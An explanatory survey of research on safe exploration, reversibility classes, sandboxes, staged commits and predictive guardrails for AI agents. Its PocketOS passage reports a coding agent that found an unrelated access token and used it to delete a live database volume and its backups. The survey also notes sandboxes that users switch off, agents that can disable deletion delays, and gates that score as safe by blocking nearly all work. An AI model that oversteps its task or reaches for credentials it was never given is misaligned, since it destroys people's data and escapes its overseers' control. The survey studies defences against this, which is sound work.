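Better engineering can't solve every version of the problem. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible from wherever they find themselves, in any environment that a computer could simulate. They prove that, with probability 1, every event either happens to such an agent or becomes inaccessible to it.

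One such event is the agent's destruction, so the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. The researchers call the second outcome being *incapacitated*, because an agent that can't harm itself by any means probably can't do much else. They compare this to psychiatric hospitals, where even a pen can be dangerous.

The argument assumes that the agent can't keep its reward close to the maximum forever. There is then always room for improvement, and an untested course of action might do better in some environment that the agent hasn't ruled out. To be sure of becoming optimal in that environment too, the agent has to keep testing everything. If each opportunity to test something carries a 0.1% chance of destruction, the agent has a 99.3% chance of destroying itself within 5,000 opportunities. A guarantee of becoming optimal doesn't protect the agent, because a trapped agent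 counts as optimal if it does as well as possible in the trap.

The theorem gives no time limit, and few people need an agent that becomes optimal in every conceivable environment. A company that wants old records deleted can accept an agent that never learns what some commands do. The result matters more as a warning about proofs that assume ergodicity. Cohen and colleagues point out that a method that relies on every mistake being recoverable may fail catastrophically when a mistake can't be undone.

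### Asking someone who knows

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) analyses a similar arrangement in which each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe across all steps. The goal is for this chance to approach the mentor's while the number of questions the agent asks grows more slowly than the number of steps. If the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 in its first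 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the analysis to agents that also seek rewards, in environments with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. Their agent asks a mentor for help and transfers what it learns between similar states. They prove that the number of questions it asks and its total shortfall in performance, called *regret*, both grow more slowly than the number of steps. They believe this may be the first proof that an agent can become both successful and self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets.

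These proofs assume that the agent can ask someone who knows the environment, which is often easier to arrange than giving the agent that knowledge in advance. But a mentor can't warn the agent about a danger the mentor doesn't know of. If the employee who answers the database agent's questions has never heard of the placeholder dates, asking about the deletion won't save the 4,000 customers. The agent also has to recognize when a new case differs from those it has asked about, and two delete commands that look alike can have very different effects.

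### From simulated rovers to real robots

Most of the early demonstrations were in simulation, but researchers have since tried safe exploration on hardware. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a limited number of models of the robot's dynamics and require the agent to satisfy the safety constraints in all of them, which avoids having to plan for every possible way the robot might behave. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the agent stays safe throughout learning with high probability, and they report safe exploration both in simulation and on a real robot. A version with an ensemble of neural networks can handle systems with many variables, which Berkenkamp and colleagues' grid could not.

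Drawing more samples reduces the chance of missing a danger. If a plan would be dangerous in 5% of the worlds that fit the data, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 independent samples would show the danger, compared with 0.6% for 100 samples. More samples don't help if the true dynamics lie outside the range that the algorithm draws from.

Other researchers let the robot make its mistakes in simulation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that limits the probability of breaking a constraint during training. If the initial policy is safe, the limit holds from the start. If it isn't, violations decline to that level. The resulting policies controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid and steered a small Crazyflie drone between waypoints without collisions, with no further training on the real machines. This is strong evidence that a policy can transfer from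 simulation to hardware, but weaker evidence about learning from real trials, because the robots learned only in simulation.

According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems that train robots in the real world generally rely on an operator to watch the robot, decide when to take over, and demonstrate the correction. In one of them, HIL-SERL, the robot learns from both its own attempts and the operator's corrections. *UniIntervene++* gives the operator's jobs to a second learned agent, which decides when to intervene, what to do instead, and when to return control. Unlike Saunders and colleagues' Blocker, which the researchers trained before it took over, this agent keeps learning alongside the robot. A person can still override both the agent and the robot.

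## What can be tested or undone before an action takes lasting effect?

A robot may have to learn by experience which situations it can get out of. Software agents can often test or undo actions more easily, because engineers can build previews, copies and undo commands into the systems the agents use. These tools help with only some actions, so researchers have begun to sort actions by how far they can be reversed.

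### Classes of reversibility

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort actions into four classes. An *idempotent* action, in their sense, changes nothing outside the agent. A *reversible* action has an exact inverse. A *compensable* action has no exact inverse, but a later action can make its result acceptable. An *irreversible* action has no remedy, or only an impractical one. They argue that only better tools, not a better planner, can make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it, for example by delaying the irreversible step.

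Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes and suggest a rule for each.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
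| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or compensate for it | Never act without approval |

R1 applies only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has permission to write that state back, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A tool that nobody has classified counts as R4.

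Reading a file is normally R0, unless the file holds a password and the agent passes it on. Editing a file is R1 if someone saved its latest version in version control before the edit. A mistaken refund is usually R3, because the company has to ask the customer to pay again. It is R2 if the company has permission to charge the card again.

Zhai and colleagues class sending an email as compensable because the sender can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi class it as R4 because the recipient may already have read it. R4 is the better default for a gate, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but not a leaked list of salaries.

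Deleting a backup is R4 if it holds the only copy of some older data. Even if the live database still contains everything, deleting its only backup changes a later deletion of the database from R1 to R4.

### Why the tool's name isn't enough

The class of an action also depends on its arguments. Previewing a change in a file editor is R0, but saving it is R1 at best. A database query that starts with SELECT, the command for reading, can still call a function that changes data.

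Whether an action can be undone also depends on the current state. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way to undo a commit in Git, the most common version-control system. It worked in ordinary cases, but when a merge was in progress, it lost the markers that recorded the merge. They also closed and reopened browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text in a rich-text editor.

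Even people who know the rules may classify the same tool differently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools, and Sufi then rated 148 of them with an AI's help. His ratings matched the draft for only 75 tools and were higher for 67, partly because he made different assumptions about who might notice a change. A tool's class therefore needs to be tested, and a gate shouldn't treat it as a fixed property of the tool.

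Before each change, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks the current state for a way to undo it. Hand-written rules specify which tool undoes which, under what conditions and at what loss. The program works backward through the proposed calls, looks for an inverse of each one, and scores the whole sequence by its least reversible step. It vetoes any sequence that scores below 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

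On simulated airline service tasks, this raised the average score of four of six models by 0.11 to 0.18, but the strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Across airline, retail and telecom tasks, only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type improved. The scores measure completed tasks rather than avoided harm, so they don't show how many vetoes were useful. A gate that considers only reversibility will refuse an irreversible action even when the customer wants it.

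### Dry runs and sandboxes

Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud servers from text files, has a "validate" command that checks the files and a "plan" command, a dry run that lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) ran both on language models' answers to 186 tasks. Depending on how the researchers prompted and corrected the model, between 6 and 15 answers passed validation but failed at the plan step. The paper traces these failures to a zip file missing from the test setup, so they are little evidence of how often a dry run catches a dangerous change. Some answers produced a valid plan that a separate policy check then rejected. A plan shows what would change, but a person or another program has to judge whether the change is acceptable.

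A dry run also needs access to whatever it previews. In *TerraProbe* (2026), only 14 of 68 Terraform modules reached a comparison of plans, because many needed cloud providers' components that the sandbox couldn't load. Adding substitutes for these components raised the number to 45.

A sandbox can reveal side effects that a dry run has no code to report, because it executes the action. A command that builds a program, for instance, may run a hidden script that alters the user's settings. But sandboxes often block operations the work requires while allowing too much access to the files inside them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found this mismatch in 41. When a sandbox blocks a legitimate command, many coding tools offer to rerun it outside the sandbox, and users who get this offer too many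 times turn the sandbox off.

### Checking an action as written

Some checks don't execute the action even on a copy. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, uses a short program to test whether a command can run as written. It makes three checks:

1. The shell's own parser checks the syntax.
2. A lookup confirms that the named program is installed.
3. The verifier compares each option in the command with those in the program's help text.

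In a test on 9,930 commands for 482 tools, the verifier caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. The syntax and program checks caught half of the invalid commands without a false alarm. All the false alarms came from options that the verifier had failed to extract from the help text. When it skipped the most ambiguous kind of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% and the catch rate stayed the same. A typical check took 2.55 milliseconds.

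Four-fifths of the test commands were invalid, far more than a competent agent would write. If 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, the improved verifier would flag 4.8 invalid and 6.7 valid commands in every 100, so most flags would be false alarms. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when it fails the syntax or program check, and issuing a warning when an option is doubtful.

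Many invalid commands would have produced an error message anyway. The method is more useful for code edits, which can go wrong without producing one. An agent may ask an editor to replace lines 40 to 52 after someone has added a line above them. The editor then replaces the wrong lines and reports success. In Althoubi's tests, such shifts caused edits by line number to corrupt the file 99.1% of the time. Edits that quoted the old code and required an exact match were never applied in the wrong place, because they failed if the quoted code wasn't there.

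Althoubi's editing program rejects an edit if the quoted passage is too short or if two places match it almost equally well. It made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51% of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a more permissive matcher. An agent can usually retry a rejected edit, so the stricter program is the better choice wherever a wrong edit might go unnoticed.

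The errors were artificial, and the study included only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real model, all of which were valid. The check also tests only whether an action can run as written, not whether it is the right action. The mail-order company's delete command would pass because it has correct syntax, names a real program and uses real options.

### Looking for evidence against an action

Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, address whether an action is right. Their method, BlackSwan, takes its name from Karl Popper's example that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, while a single black one disproves it. Before an agent changes anything, the method does the following:

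1. *Expect.* The model predicts what the action will accomplish.
2. *Suspect.* It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, and links each one to a part of the code.
3. *Test.* It looks for evidence of each suspicion in what it has already seen or through read-only actions, and marks the suspicion true, false or deferred.
4. If any suspicion is true, the agent drafts a different action. Otherwise the original goes ahead.

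For the customer database, the model might predict that the deletion will remove about 8,000 inactive customers, but flag that some last-order dates may not be real. Reading a few of the matching rows would confirm that they aren't, which would stop the deletion.

The BlackSwan paper tests its method on the harder part of AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps on a person's behalf. Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% of tasks when it executed every action immediately and 84.7% with BlackSwan. ACCORD, a method that checks whether an action's conditions hold, reached 63.5% in the BlackSwan paper's reconstruction and 69.8% in its own paper.

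In a separate comparison without extended reasoning, the researchers varied what the model looked for and whether it wrote down its list before testing.

| What the model looks for | List written beforehand | No written list |
|---|---|---|
| Ways the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Conditions the action needs | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for flaws helped only when the model committed to a list of concerns before checking any of them. Oh and colleagues explain that a model that checks concerns as it raises them tends to raise ones it expects to dismiss.

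On the three models that gained most, this procedure completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as acting at once, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. It also depends on the model raising the right suspicion, and an agent with no knowledge of placeholder dates may fail to suspect one. A deferred suspicion doesn't stop the action, because some doubts can be settled only by acting. Proceeding may be reasonable for an edit, but for an R4 action a gate should send unresolved suspicions to a person.

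### Snapshots and staged commits

Other methods let the agent act in a way that can be undone. A *snapshot* is a saved state that someone can restore later. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), copying a folder or using Git saves files but not running programs, so restoring the copy loses any debugging session in progress. A snapshot of a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, can save running programs and takes between 0.2 and 2 seconds.

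A *staged commit* holds changes back until someone approves them. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built, stores an agent's changes separately from the real files but shows the agent the files as if the changes had taken effect. It takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect what the command did and undo it. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user for approval before the agent opens sensitive files.

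Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the goal, but they remained staged, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. Users also get better information from reviewing the actual changes than from a prompt that shows only a command, although a tired user can still approve the wrong changes.

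Staging works for files because the file system controls when a change takes effect. *Cordon* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that also use outside services. It can roll back local files and data, but it holds messages and other external effects until the whole task passes validation. An agent can't stage everything, though. If it needs a reply to an email before continuing, it has to send the email.

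### Compensating actions and outside services

Once an effect has left the system, it can only be compensated for, for example by cancelling a booking. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensating action is a separate operation, which needs its own permissions and can fail. *Atomix* (2026) records the outcome of each attempt to abandon a task. An effect is *clean* if compensation succeeded, *leaked* if an irreversible action had already gone out, and *unresolved* if compensation failed or left something behind. Even if an agent holds two irreversible actions until the end, the second may fail after the first has succeeded.

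Sandboxes and snapshots don't include the banks, airlines or people that react to an action. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) concludes that a system can't compensate for these reactions and can only control whether and when others can see an effect.

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services attach a task's identifier to everything the task causes, so that they can later reverse all of it, and that they offer lightweight private copies for agents to experiment on. At present, an agent that triggers a payment by mistake can often do little more than send a compensating request and rely on an identifier that stops the service from carrying out the same request twice.

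### When the state changes after the check

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the agent acts, which security researchers call a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examined 66 tasks in which agents used several tools, and found that 56 were open to this error because a step relied on information that could have changed since the agent read it. According to a review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the study's three defences together reduced the share of executed runs with this flaw only from 12% to 8%.

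*Nexus* (2026) describes a small demonstration in which an agent chose option A on a web page and another program then switched the selection to B. Without a check for changes, the agent's next action applied to B in both attempts. The same happened when the check was on but no new snapshot had recorded the switch, so this kind of check works only if the change has been recorded.

It is safer for the action itself to include a check that what the agent saw hasn't changed. In *StagedWorkspace* (2026), each staged file operation carries a hash, a short fingerprint of the file version the agent started from. If the file's current hash is different, the system holds the operation for review. A database can do something similar with a command that changes a row only if the row still has the values the agent read.

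### Other people's work

Undoing an action can also do harm when several people share a system. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and a colleague edit it afterwards, then tried to reverse the agent's edit. Restoring a snapshot from before the agent's edit erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A merge that compared the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file preserved the colleague's work. It removed only the agent's edit when the agent and colleague had changed different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they had changed the same line. Restoring the snapshot would have passed a test that checked only whether the file was back in its original state.

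Changes can conflict without touching the same text. In an example from *Aegis OS* (2026), one coding agent renames a function on line 1 of a program while another adds a call to the old name on line 40. The edits merge cleanly, but the program no longer works. To catch such conflicts, the system can combine the changes in a private copy and run a test command there before it alters the shared files.

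### Three ways to handle the customer database

For a dry run, the mail-order company's agent could open a transaction, delete the rows, count them by last-order date and roll everything back. The count would reveal the 4,000 placeholder dates, but not how the acquired shop's ordering system would respond to the deletion. Any order that needed to update one of the rows would also have to wait until the rollback.

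With a snapshot, the company could restore the rows the agent deleted at 9 a.m. even if customers didn't complain until 3 p.m. But if the two shops took 300 orders in between, restoring the whole database would erase those orders. The company should instead copy back only the 4,000 missing customer records and check whether any of those customers had opened a new account in the meantime. Neither method would win back customers who gave up when they found their accounts missing.

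A staged deletion would mark the 12,000 rows as deleted, hide them from other programs, and remove them permanently after 30 days. If the 4,000 active customers each order once a year on average, about 22 would try to order in the first two days (4,000 × 2/365). Their failed orders would reveal the mistake while the company could still fix it by removing the marks. This works only if the ordering system treats marked rows as deleted. Otherwise, orders will go through as usual until the rows are removed.

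The program that finally removes the rows should check the dates again. This check protects a customer who returns to the company's main shop during the 30 days, but not the acquired shop's customers, whose placeholder dates never change. The company should therefore also do the dry run, which takes little effort and exposes the error.

### PocketOS and the backups

A staged deletion also fails if the agent can skip the waiting period. An agent did this unintentionally on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a car-rental software firm. The firm's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor and was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud provider. It searched for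 an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to delete the volume, which held the live database.

Crane reported that the deletion also removed the backups and that PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy. His claim matches Railway's documentation, which states that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says instead that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway recovered the data, and Crane confirmed this on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used. On either account, PocketOS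 had no recent backup that it could restore by itself.

Crane also wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project and environment, but conceded that the setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to create.

Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped, which gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it. The agent used Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate and permanent. A Railway employee had explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April. After the PocketOS incident, the company extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle*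 (2026), and also delayed the deletion of backups.

Delaying a deletion doesn't protect data from an agent that can turn off the delay. ScyllaDB, a database company, used to delete a cluster's backups along with the cluster and now keeps them for a day by default. But customers can disable this through the same programming interface that deletes the cluster, so an agent with full access could too. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues note that Git keeps a project's history in an ordinary folder, which an agent working on the project can delete.

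Companies also need to practise recovery before they depend on it. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway customer reported that a volume awaiting deletion showed as attached and ready, but that every attempt to read its files failed.

PocketOS never gave its agent the token for this task, so limiting the credentials you give an agent isn't enough if it can find others on the same machine. The mail-order company should keep its backups under a separate account and store that account's credentials where the agent can't read them. No credential the agent can reach should allow it to delete those backups or shorten their retention period.

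## Does predicting consequences make LLM agents safer?

An agent can use a dry run or a copy only if the system offers one, and most websites don't. It can still use a language model to predict an action's likely consequences. A *predictive guardrail* is a gate that blocks an action, or sends it back for revision, because a world model predicts harm from it. Such gates have reduced rule-breaking in several tests, but some of the measures used also improve when a gate simply stops the agent from working.

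### From ranking clicks to vetoing them

In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced WebDreamer, an early attempt to make web agents predict the outcome of an action before taking it. An agent can try several routes on a test site and reset the site after each one, but on a real site it may submit an order or change a privacy setting, which going back a page doesn't undo. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a similar motive in *Web Agents with World Models*, citing agents that repeatedly bought a non-refundable flight ticket.

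WebDreamer does the following at each step:

1. A language model proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones.
2. A world model describes how each remaining action would change the page.
3. A language model scores each imagined result as 1 (completes the task), 0.5 (on track) or 0 (wrong), and the system averages several scores.
4. The agent executes the action with the highest average and starts again from the real page.

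Scoring actions by their predicted results, with GPT-4o as the world model, raised success from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks on real websites. Scoring actions without predicting their results gave only a small gain. Looking two or three steps ahead worked less well than looking one step ahead, because the model simulated clicks on things that weren't on the page it had predicted.

WebDreamer scores candidate actions and executes the highest-scoring one, even if all of them would do harm. Its tests measured how many tasks it completed, not whether it avoided harm.

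### Do plans made in a text world work outside it?

A gate that relies on a world model needs predictions that stay accurate over a whole task. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to simulate the environment. The training data included 40,000 recorded runs by GPT-4o in each of three text games, and 70,000 in WebShop, a simulated shop where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. The 99% accuracy quoted earlier for household chores comes from this study. In WebShop, the Qwen model predicted 79% of responses exactly.

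The researchers then had seven agents attempt tasks entirely inside the world model, and replayed the same actions in the real game or shop. Their *consistency ratio* divides the success rate of the replayed plans by the agents' success rate when they act in the real environment from the start. These are the averages for the Qwen world model:

| Environment | Success when acting directly | Success inside the world model | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
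|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

Shopping transfers worst because the world model generates made-up search results. An agent can find a suitable kettle in the simulated shop and then fail because the real shop lists different products. When the simulation started from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

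The high ratios for the household and science games may overstate how well the method works. In those games, the world model received a full description of the starting state, including the contents of closed cupboards that the agent couldn't see into. A gate on a live system would rarely have that much information. But the TextWorld model did well without such a description, so hidden information can't fully explain the results.

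Predictions were also less reliable for weaker agents. GPT-4o-mini's ratio in WebShop was only 0.16, because it often did things that GPT-4o had not done in the training runs. Training a world model on runs by four different agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio in SciWorld from 0.49 to 0.81. Missing examples are a particular problem for gates because, as with Saunders and colleagues' Blocker, safer agents provide fewer examples of danger.

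### A gate at the checkout

Li and colleagues also used the world model to check one irreversible action. Checking out in WebShop ends the task, whatever is in the basket. Before a checkout, the world model predicts whether the purchase would succeed. The agent buys if the model predicts success and otherwise keeps shopping. The table shows the success rate for different limits on the number of checks.

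| Agent | No checks | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

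Every agent did better with the gate than without it, but four of the seven did best with two or four checks and worse with fifty. The researchers attribute this decline to rejected purchases, which stay in the agent's record and change what it does next. After many rejections, the agent no longer behaves like the one in the training runs, and the world model predicts the agent's results less accurately.

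Retrying also gives the gate more chances to approve a wrong purchase. Suppose the gate catches 90% of wrong purchases, its errors are independent, and the agent keeps proposing different wrong products. The chance that the gate approves at least one of them is 10% after one proposal, 19% after two, 65% after ten and over 99% after fifty. False alarms also send the agent away from the right product.

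The evidence that a few checks help is stronger than the evidence that many checks hurt. GPT-4-turbo's gain of 15.6 points with two checks is too large to attribute to chance, but its later fall of 7.7 points with more checks could be chance, because WebShop's test set has only 200 tasks. GPT-4o kept improving up to fifty checks. The success rates also don't measure how many wrong purchases the gate stopped, because buying nothing and buying the wrong item both count as failures.

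### SafePred

The checkout gate predicts only whether the task will succeed. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that predicts whether an action will break a safety rule, either immediately or later. In the paper's example, an agent replaces the computer's own version of Python to get a project running. This works, but system programs that depended on the old version stop working, and the user may have to reinstall the operating system.

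SafePred supervises agents that operate a computer through its screen:

1. A language model turns safety documents into a list of rules. SafePred adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's goal.
2. For each proposed action, a language model acting as the world model predicts what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example by creating an obstacle that the agent can't remove. It doesn't simulate the steps in between, because errors would build up.
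3. The world model names the rules that the action would break, and the system turns these into a risk score.
4. If the score is no higher than a set threshold, the agent acts. Otherwise the world model explains the risk and suggests an alternative, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action.

In one case, an agent was trying to run a script that required an administrator's password. SafePred predicted that the agent would enter "password" as a guess, and after the warning the agent left the prompt for the user to answer.

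The researchers tested SafePred on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. WASP covers *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read. OS-Harm has tasks in ordinary desktop programs. HarmonyGuard is a guardrail that judges actions from the current state alone.

| Guardrail | Rules obeyed, WASP | Tasks completed, WASP | Rules obeyed, OS-Harm | Tasks completed, OS-Harm |
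|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 63.1% | 87.0% | 22.0% |
| HarmonyGuard | 92.9% | 76.2% | 93.0% | 24.0% |
| SafePred | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.0% | 35.0% |

SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens and tripled the time taken, which is reasonable given the size of the gains. HarmonyGuard took about as long as SafePred.

The evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm, its main purpose, is much weaker. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involved delayed risks, and GPT-4o obeyed the rules in 41 of them without any guardrail. SafePred and a general safety prompt each raised this to 44, but the agent completed only one task with the prompt. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35%, which is actually the rate for all the OS-Harm tasks. The paper's other figures imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred and 10 without a guardrail.

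SafePred was also only slightly better than HarmonyGuard at recognizing unsafe actions. When Chen and colleagues had both systems label recorded actions from WASP, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. SafePred's large lead in completed tasks therefore probably comes more from its advice on what to do instead than from better detection of unsafe actions.

### Advice and vetoes compared

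Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, separated the effect of having a prediction from the effect of having to obey it. They tested four agents in three modes, the first of which provided no predictions. In the *advisory* mode, an agent could query a world model about an action but was free to ignore the prediction. In the *binding* mode, a gate based on SafePred's design checked each eligible action and blocked it if the predicted risk was too high. After a block, the agent had to propose another action, which the gate also checked. In the main comparison, the same language model served as both agent and world model.

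The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, where agents do office work under limits on which tools and information they may use. An agent starts with a safety score of 100 and loses points for breaking the limits. It gets partial credit for unfinished work. The household tasks came from IS-Bench, which counts how many tasks an agent completes and how many it completes with confirmed safety.

| Agent | Predictions | Digital safety score | Digital completion score | Household tasks completed | Completed safely |
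|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 76.8 | 83.6 | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| | Advisory | 73.4 | 84.4 | 77.6% | 24.2% |
| | Binding | 85.1 | 82.4 | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | None | 69.5 | 88.1 | 96.2% | 20.4% |
| | Advisory | 70.1 | 88.2 | 96.8% | 20.0% |
| | Binding | 72.2 | 88.2 | 92.6% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None | 64.4 | 85.7 | 98.7% | 28.3% |
| | Advisory | 62.5 | 84.2 | 96.6% | 28.9% |
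| | Binding | 74.5 | 77.3 | 94.2% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | None | 72.5 | 89.8 | 97.5% | 27.5% |
| | Advisory | 75.1 | 83.3 | 95.0% | 22.0% |
| | Binding | 78.3 | 85.2 | 94.0% | 26.0% |

The binding gate raised the digital safety score of all four agents by 2.7 to 10.1 points. GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed less work as a result, while the other two lost little or nothing. Only Gemini safely completed clearly more of the household tasks. With the gate, agents used 6.3 times as many tokens on the digital tasks as they did without prediction (about 850,000 per task instead of 135,000), and about three times as many on the household tasks.

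Advisory predictions had no consistent effect on safety. Agents requested predictions in 25% to 47% of digital tasks and in at most 16% of household tasks. In the digital tasks, they usually changed their next action after seeing a prediction, but the new action was seldom safer. This fits what Qian and colleagues found when they let agents decide whether to simulate.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never called the prediction tool in the household tasks, yet its rate of safe completion was 5.5 percentage points lower in the advisory mode. Predictions can't have caused that drop, though the availability of the tool might have. In the digital tasks, Zhao and colleagues report safety scores from 76.8 to 78.8 for three Qwen baselines without predictions. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points in those tasks is not much larger than that spread, but the gains for Qwen and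 GLM are harder to dismiss as noise.

The paper's title is fair because the gate didn't help every agent in both environments. But the paper's digital results support a binding gate more strongly than its conclusion suggests.

### Warnings about later steps

The researchers also used recorded runs to test the predictions separately. A model saw a run up to a certain action and judged whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. Several models caught far fewer of the dangerous later actions than of the immediate ones, although the decline wasn't steady and one model trained to simulate environments did fairly well on later actions too.

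Overall accuracy didn't show this because most actions are harmless. If 10% of actions are dangerous, a model that never gives a warning is right 90% of the time but misses every dangerous action. The paper calls the share of dangerous actions a model catches *risk recall*, and this is the figure to check when someone describes a safety predictor as accurate.

Predicting an action's consequences three steps ahead is hard partly because the model also has to predict what the agent will do in between. If a gate checks every action, missing such a danger at first often does no harm, because the gate can still block the dangerous step when the agent proposes it. But when the early step does the damage, the gate has to catch it before it runs. For example, if an agent has already replaced the system's version of Python, a later warning that other programs will fail doesn't undo the change.

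### A gate that looks safe because nothing gets done

In their most telling experiment, Zhao and colleagues reversed the predictions before the gate used them. The gate now blocked what the world model considered safe and let through what it considered dangerous. They also tried replacing only the explanation with irrelevant text, and replacing the prediction with the checked result of running the action in a sandbox. These are Qwen's scores on the digital tasks:

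| What the gate and the agent received | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| The original verdict with an irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox results | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Qwen got its best safety score in this table when the gate's predictions were deliberately reversed. Most actions are harmless, so the reversed gate blocked most of the work, and an agent that does almost nothing has few chances to break a rule. With reversed predictions, Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

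A high safety score alone is therefore no evidence that a gate can recognize danger. It is more informative when read with the completion score. The normal gate made Qwen safer while lowering its completion score by only 1.2 points, which it couldn't have done by obstructing everything.

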